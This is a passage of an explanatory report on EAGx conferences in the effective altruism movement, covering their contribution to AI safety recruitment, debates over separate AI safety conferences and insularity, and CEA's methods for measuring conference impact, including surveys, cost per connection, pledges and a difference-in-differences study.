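The 2020 survey is mainly of historical interest, since most of the influences that respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018, when EAGx was small. Rose, who ran it, invited people the funder or its advisers knew and thought promising, and about 200 took part. CEA as a whole ranked among the most important organizations, but Rose's summary gives no separate figure for either conference series. On one measure, direct interactions with particular people accounted for about 30% of the credit and written or recorded content for about 15%. That is encouraging for events built around one-on-one meetings, though people also meet in many other places. Rose warned that the survey mostly captured success stories and would miss anyone the movement had driven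 away.

The movement's own 2024 survey reports EAGx separately from EA Global. Almost 15% of respondents selected EAGx as important in getting them involved, up from about 4% in 2019. The rise is partly to be expected, because there were far more EAGx conferences after 2021. The figure was 23% among highly engaged respondents and 5% among the less engaged, with a similar gap for EA Global. Conferences may deepen people's involvement, but they also select for people who are already involved, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

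However, that survey asked about joining effective altruism, and many respondents work on other causes or on none. Coefficient Giving surveyed the relevant people but grouped EAGx with other conferences. Neither survey therefore measures EAGx's contribution to AI safety, though at most 12% of Coefficient Giving's 2023 respondents could have put an EAGx among their top four influences.

### Separate conferences for AI safety

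Some people in AI safety would prefer a separate conference. Linsefors, who organizes smaller events, proposed an "AI Safety Global" for people who went to EA Global or EAGx only to talk to others in the field. She thought the existing arrangement was bad both for them and for attendees who had come to discuss other causes. Each major research group could present its latest results at a yearly conference, which would help because people in the field were using the same words in different ways. She wanted the conference to be independent of CEA's brand so that AI safety would not be a branch of effective altruism.

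A member of CEA's events team agreed with most of this but hoped that AI safety researchers would keep coming to EA Global and EAGx. They gave a 75% chance that the team would support an AI safety event for at least 100 people before the end of 2024, and a 55% chance that it would support one for at least 500. Research groups and funders had not yet agreed to back such an event. Specialist events now exist outside CEA, and Coefficient Giving funds several, including The Curve and those run by the research organization FAR.AI.

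Others want to separate AI safety from effective altruism for EA's sake. Global health and animal welfare had their own movements before EA took them up, but AI safety developed largely within EA and could crowd out other causes. Supporters of a split argue that if AI safety had its own groups and conferences, EA could return to asking which problems matter most. Critics reply that many people chose AI safety by asking that question, and it would be odd to send them elsewhere because of their answer. Critics also say that mixed conferences are among the few places where people who disagree about causes still meet. Supporters expect enough AI safety people to keep attending EA events for those conversations to continue.

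Recruitment makes the disagreement harder to settle. A global health charity can turn extra money into bednets without recruiting anyone to a movement, but AI safety needs people who can work out for themselves what to do. Recruiters will therefore often see more value in a newcomer who picks AI. The movement could fill up with AI safety people because recruiters looked for them, and its members could then take those numbers as evidence that the cause deserves priority. New AI safety researchers are also easier to count than people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. An EAGx team that reports only career changes into AI will have the same incentive to favor newcomers who pick AI.

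Amsterdam's programme shows little sign of AI crowding out other causes. AI accounted for 19% of sessions, a modest share given that 31% of respondents to the movement's 2024 survey named AI risk as their top cause and 29% named global health and poverty. AI can be more prominent on the Forum, where one newcomer from an introductory workshop found that at least six of the eleven threads on the front page were about AI and wondered what had happened to the other causes.

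Linsefors is probably right that a specialist conference is the better use of a weekend for a researcher who has already settled on AI safety. An EAGx offers more to someone still choosing between causes, or to someone with useful experience in another field who hasn't yet considered AI.

### The charge of insularity

Organizers can also make an EAGx too inward-looking through their choice of speakers. The Singapore team's call for suggestions favoured people from established EA organizations or with a record of involvement in the movement. Outside experts needed "a clear, vetted connection to EA principles" and a strong case that attendees would benefit (EAGxSingapore, 2026). This rule helps keep out irrelevant talks, but it can also exclude informed critics who lack such a connection.

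The Amsterdam organizers recruited speakers more widely. Herbert was proud to have speakers who were respected outside effective altruism, including Susi Snyder of ICAN, the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, and Paul Meerts, a former deputy director of the Clingendael Institute, which trains diplomats. The head of Helen Keller Intl, a large global health charity, attended her first EAGx there.

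The AI sessions were less broad. All seven listed speakers came from AI safety groups, 80,000 Hours or Coefficient Giving, and none came from an AI company. Lisa Gotoh, who leads international AI strategy for the Netherlands, also spoke at the conference, but her session was about creating change from inside government. A newcomer could therefore have attended every AI session without hearing from anyone who thought the field was mistaken about the risks. Organizers could easily add a public debate with a well-informed sceptic.

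The community's small size can also blur roles. One respondent to CEA's survey, who had attended either an EAGx or a retreat, met someone who recommended applying for a planning grant and later evaluated the application. It succeeded, and the grant paid for full-time work. CEA listed this among its top outcomes, and it may have been an excellent grant, but an outsider with an equally good project would not have had that introduction. Funders who take one-on-ones should tell their colleagues whom they have encouraged to apply, and let someone else decide on those applications.

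In September 2026 the effective altruism movement's role in AI became a political target in the United States. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Department of War had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that a senior Pentagon official had called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The officials objected to the movement's warnings about AI and its influence on policy. EAGx is involved only indirectly, as one of the ways people reach the AI companies and policy organizations where many effective altruists work. The attacks could still affect who attends. Washington's EAGx aims to attract policy professionals, and federal employees may now hesitate to appear on its attendee list.

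CEA bars partisan activity at its conferences because the charities that host them can't legally support it. Speakers may argue for or against a policy, including one on AI, but they may not endorse candidates, raise campaign funds or tell people which party to vote against. Even praising a candidate's record on biosecurity shortly before an election breaks the rules. Organizers who invite politicians or campaigners to speak about AI regulation should explain these rules beforehand.

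## How the effects of EAGx are measured

CEA judges an EAGx mainly by what attendees report. It surveys them at the end of the conference and contacts some again a few months later. Organizers' write-ups usually give how likely attendees were, on average, to recommend the event, the number of connections per attendee, and the cost per connection.

### Ratings, connections and pledges

Likelihood to recommend is the average answer on a ten-point scale. Attendees gave 8.5 at EAGxBerkeley in 2022, 8.7 at EAGxCambridge in 2023 and 8.86 at Amsterdam in 2025. Organizers might be able to spot a bad conference from its score, but differences this small are little help in ranking good ones. Herbert also reported that Amsterdam had a net promoter score of 63. This score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Many businesses use it, so organizers can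 compare an EAGx with events outside the movement. Both figures measure satisfaction, which may not match how much good attendees go on to do. For example, someone who leaves with doubts about a cause they were attached to may go on to do much more good, even if they feel they got little from the weekend.

A connection is someone an attendee met at the event and would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. This includes old acquaintances they hadn't felt able to approach before. CEA relies on this measure because it funds EAGx "primarily to connect the community" (in the words of its guidance to organizers), hoping that some of the people who meet will work together.

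In *The best EA Global yet and other updates*, CEA agreed with a reader's complaint that it counted connections without asking whether they led to anything. Some surveys now also ask about "impactful" connections, such as a possible collaborator or someone who might know of a job. Cambridge attendees made about 4,200 connections and considered about 1,700 of them impactful, though the organizers warned that people rarely know which connections will matter.

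One critic, who had been to about five EA Global and EAGx conferences, argued that the measure rewards pleasant conversations that people soon forget. Six months after those conferences, the critic would have asked almost nobody they met there for a favour, but they still considered nearly everyone from a single retreat a decade earlier a friend.

The cost per connection is the cost per attendee divided by the average number of connections. For Amsterdam, that is €387 divided by 10, or €38.70.

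| | Cost per connection | In US dollars | What the cost includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam 2025 | €38.70 | about $45 | Venue, catering, contractors and advertising |
| Cambridge 2023 | £53 | $67 | All costs, including core organizers' pay |
| Cambridge 2023 | £43.46 | $55 | The same, without core organizers' pay |

Amsterdam was cheaper on either basis. Contractors did most of the organizing, so its cost figure includes most of the organizers' pay, though perhaps not Herbert's salary from the national group. Both conferences used volunteers, and Cambridge kept its cost down by limiting travel grants. New York in 2023 had more connections per attendee than either, at about 10.8, but the EAGxNYC organizers considered their cost per connection high because of the venue.

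Amsterdam's average of 10 connections per attendee comes from a survey that 159 of the 517 attendees answered. If the other 358 made five connections each, the cost per connection was about €59. The totals also count a connection twice if both attendees report it.

Survey respondents also report their plans. At Cambridge, 82% of respondents planned to take at least one action from a list, and 14.5% said they would found an EA organization. The organizers advised treating these answers with some skepticism. CEA's follow-up surveys show that some such plans fade within months, but fewer people answer those surveys.

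Donation pledges are easier to verify. At the Amsterdam conference, 26 people promised to give 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, and 31 took a trial pledge. Giving What We Can values a full pledge at $15,000 in extra donations over its lifetime and a trial pledge at a tenth of that. By that estimate, the Amsterdam pledges would be worth about $436,000, nearly twice what the conference cost. The estimate excludes money people would have given without pledging, but it doesn't adjust for people who would have pledged without attending. In *Building sustainable momentum*, Zach and Oscar (2026) report 151 full pledges and 205 trial pledges at EA Global and EAGx events in 2025, though they hadn't yet worked out how much of the credit belonged to CEA.

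### CEA's comparison with retreats

*Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (Base, 2023) is CEA's most detailed published evaluation of EAGx. Ollie Base, also known as Ollie Rodriguez, ran the programme he was evaluating. He used a survey with roughly 500 respondents who had attended an EAGx or a CEA-funded retreat in the second half of 2022. Most of the retreats were for EA group organizers. This is the same survey in which the EAGxSingapore attendee credited the conference with their place at MATS.

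Base asked how many connections people had made and what else they had gained, then scored each written answer for its likely impact:

- **50 points:** starting a project in an EA cause area
- **20 points:** getting a job, internship or full-time grant at an EA organization
- **10 points:** shifting focus to an EA cause area
- **5 points:** meeting a collaborator for a later project
- **1 point:** meeting someone who inspires the attendee to take an opportunity or cause more seriously

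He reduced each score according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event. He also asked organizers what they would have done without CEA's support, and estimated that about 16% of the value of the EAGx conferences and 35% of the value of the retreats would have existed anyway. The "counterfactual" figures below exclude that share.

| | EAGx | Retreats |
| --- | --- | --- |
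| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 |
| Total cost, including staff time | $3.14 million | $203,000 |
| Cost per attendee | $880 | $1,573 |
| Connections per attendee | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Cost per counterfactual connection | $152 | $310 |
| Cost per counterfactual outcome point | $1,219 | $1,711 |
| Cost per point, with scores capped at 5 | $1,639 | $1,724 |

Base concluded that EAGx was about 1.8 times as cost-effective as the retreats, mostly because it cost less per person. He thought the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3 and was about 75% confident that EAGx was more cost-effective. The $152 figure isn't comparable with the Amsterdam and Cambridge figures, since it includes CEA's staff time and leaves out connections that would have happened anyway.

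For the last row of the table, Base lowered every score above 5 to 5, because a reader suspected that a few very high scores were driving the result. The gap in cost per point nearly vanished. Base had given 18 answers more than 5 points, including the EAGxSingapore attendee's, and all 18 came from EAGx. He replied to the reader that new jobs and teams are exactly what CEA wants from its events and deserve a lot of weight.

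That is reasonable, but the survey can't show that retreats produce fewer big successes. About 90% of responses came from EAGx attendees and only about 50 from people at retreats. If both groups were equally likely to report a big success, there would still be roughly a 13% chance that none of those 50 did.

Base also sorted the written answers by type in *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?* (Rodriguez, 2023). Learning about careers and causes came up more often than connections, even though one question was specifically about connections. Cost per connection therefore leaves out much of what attendees value. Base still thought organizers should probably concentrate on connections, because people can learn about careers and causes online but have few other chances to meet in person.

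### Whether the online conference is in the average

Base lists five in-person conferences, in Australia, Singapore, Berlin, Rotterdam and Berkeley, as does his introduction to the series, *CEA Community Events Retrospective*. He appears to have also included EAGxVirtual in his overall averages for EAGx. He gives an average of 7.8 connections for the in-person conferences and 3.7 for the online one. Five conferences at 7.8 and one at 3.7 average 7.1, which is his overall figure. The same calculation for impactful connections gives 3.0, which also matches.

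The attendance figures are consistent with this. Berkeley had 550 to 600 attendees, and EAGxRotterdam's announcement (2022) gave a limit of 500. Without EAGxVirtual, the conferences in Australia, Singapore and Berlin would have needed nearly 2,500 attendees between them, although the Australian one accepted only about 300 people the following year. Almost 900 people joined EAGxVirtual, according to *Progress Open Thread* (Berezhnoi, 2022).

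If Base did include those 900 people, at $80 each, the in-person conferences cost about $1,150 per attendee, and a retreat cost 1.4 times as much per person instead of 1.8. The cost per counterfactual connection rises only to about $172, because online attendees made few connections, so EAGx still costs less than the retreats on that measure. But with scores capped at 5, its cost per outcome point rises above $1,800, slightly more than that of the retreats. The evidence that EAGx produces connections at lower cost is therefore fairly robust, but the evidence that it produces better outcomes for the money depends on a few large successes.

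Taken alone, EAGxVirtual was the most cost-effective event Base examined. It cost $50 to $80 per person, depending on whether he counted everyone who registered or only those online for at least a few hours. Its attendees got about half as much value as attendees of an in-person EAGx, at roughly a tenth of the cost.

One reader objected that attendees' time should also be counted. If an online conference takes half as much time and gives half as much value, the two formats give equal value per hour. Suppose an in-person conference costs $800 and takes 20 hours, an online one costs $80 and takes 10 hours, and an hour is worth $50. The in-person conference then costs $1,800 in total and the online one $580, or $1,160 for the same amount of value. Counting time reduces the online format's advantage from five times to about one and a half times.

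A weak event can also look cost-effective because it was very cheap. A charity director mentioned an online conference that cost $200 for 75 people, but didn't know anyone who thought the format was any good.

### The Australian before-and-after study

These measures all depend on attendees judging what a conference did for them. Two organizers of the 2023 Australian conference tried to avoid this by asking people about their lives before and after it, and the results are in *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (Fodor and Tidmarsh, 2024).

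One study surveyed 65 people who were about to attend a conference and 69 who did not attend, most of whom it reached through a mailing list and Facebook groups. Six months later, 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees answered again. The 20 numerical questions covered donations, friends in the movement, events attended, views on different causes, and how recently people had done things such as volunteering or applying for a job.

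The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Attendees' donations over six months rose by A$43 on average, while non-attendees' fell by A$1,263. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an apparent effect of A$1,306. The p-value was 0.004, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in a thousand.

Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't believe this result, because many Australians make one large donation in June, at the end of the tax year. The first survey covered June and the second didn't, so an annual donor would have seemed to stop giving. When they removed the likely annual donors, the difference shrank to A$341, with a p-value of 0.09. No other numerical measure changed significantly.

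The most awkward result for CEA is that Fodor and Tidmarsh found no significant change in how many people in the movement attendees knew well enough to ask a favour, which is close to CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees started with an average of 12.9, so the number should have risen by more than half if they had each gained and kept seven or eight more, as Base's figures suggest. Yet when Base asked attendees again after several months how many connections they had made, they gave about the same number as before. New connections may replace old ones, or people may count their friends inaccurately, as with one non-attendee who reported 200 friends in the first survey and 100 in the second.

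### How much the null result shows

Even at the start, attendees had more than twice as many friends in the movement as non-attendees, went to more events and gave less money, probably because more of them were students. The method doesn't require the groups to start at the same level, as one of the authors pointed out in reply to a critic. But it does assume that they would have changed in the same way without the conference, which may not be true of students and established professionals.

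About 42% of each group dropped out between the surveys. Nobody knows how they would have answered, but the researchers thought that the attendees who dropped out were probably those the conference had affected least, which would make the conference look more effective than it was.

The sample was also too small. A commenter estimated that the study had about a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales, equivalent to a fifth of people moving up one step. Raising this chance, called statistical power, to 80% would take some 200 people in each group. At the Australian survey's response and dropout rates, organizers would need to invite about 1,500 attendees, or nearly half of everyone who went to an EAGx in 2025.

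CEA's events team welcomed the study but said it wouldn't change their view of how EAGx works. They think much of the value comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator, and a survey that measures averages would probably miss them. If one attendee in ten had such an experience, the follow-up would have included about four of them. But CEA wants attendees to donate more and make lasting connections, and the team acknowledged that the lack of a long-term change in either was interesting.

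Some people can also do more good without becoming more involved. One commenter already gave away half their income and helped run a local group before moving into biosecurity, work they considered far more valuable. Few of the survey's questions would have detected this change.

Another critic argued that the average could not have been very informative about EAGx's effects. In a community that is neither growing nor shrinking, some members become more involved while others drift away, so the average stays flat. EAGx could be causing much of the increase in involvement, or preventing a steeper decline, even though the average doesn't change.

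One of the authors replied that any boost should be strongest in the months after a conference, so attendees should have reported more activity in the second survey than in the first. The critic answered that the benefits might last for years, in which case regular attendees would look the same before and after any one conference. The author accepted this, but said that another conference would then do little for regular attendees. First-timers should still show an effect, but measuring it would take a larger sample.

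The author's reply is an argument against the idea that each EAGx gives everyone a large boost, but it doesn't rule out that people attend when they are unusually enthusiastic and that the conference keeps their enthusiasm from fading. The author considered this possibility the biggest problem with the analysis.

Random selection would deal with many of these objections. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest taking about 60 applicants on the borderline of acceptance and admitting half of them at random. But at one conference this would give just 30 people per group, fewer than in the study, and organizers would learn little about the strongest applicants. Organizers could instead follow people who were accepted but cancelled. Too few people did so in Australia, but there might be enough across several years of EAGx and EA Global.

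### Counting people in high-impact jobs

In 2025 CEA began to track how many people reach each level of involvement in a given year. Li and colleagues give these totals:

| Tier | Example of how people qualify | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2. Exploring | Clicking a link in the EA newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| 3. Actively involved | Attending an EAGx | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 4. Committing to impact | Attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 |
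| 5. Actualizing impact | Holding a high-impact job after using a CEA programme | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

Anyone who qualifies for tier 3 or 4 also counts in the tiers below it. Tier 5 comes closest to measuring the career changes that CEA hopes for. It consists of people who used a CEA programme in the previous three calendar years and whose public LinkedIn profiles list a job that CEA classes as high-impact. In November 2025, CEA lost access to the data it needed, so the 2025 total is partly extrapolated.

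Li and colleagues say they aren't claiming that CEA caused these career moves. About 30% of the growth came from people who already had such jobs when they first used a CEA programme. Someone who clicked on one newsletter link and later joined an AI safety organization counts the same as someone who found a job there through an EAGx. CEA hasn't published a separate figure for EAGx attendees, so funders can't use tier 5 to judge the conferences.

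CEA doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of EAGx's effects since Base's. In 2024 its events team said it had been doing more evaluation and hoped to share it soon. Zach and Oscar acknowledged in their 2026 report that CEA still needed better evaluation to assess its cost-effectiveness. Rory Fenton joined in January 2026 to lead that work. The next month he wrote that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority, but he was still "in learning mode".
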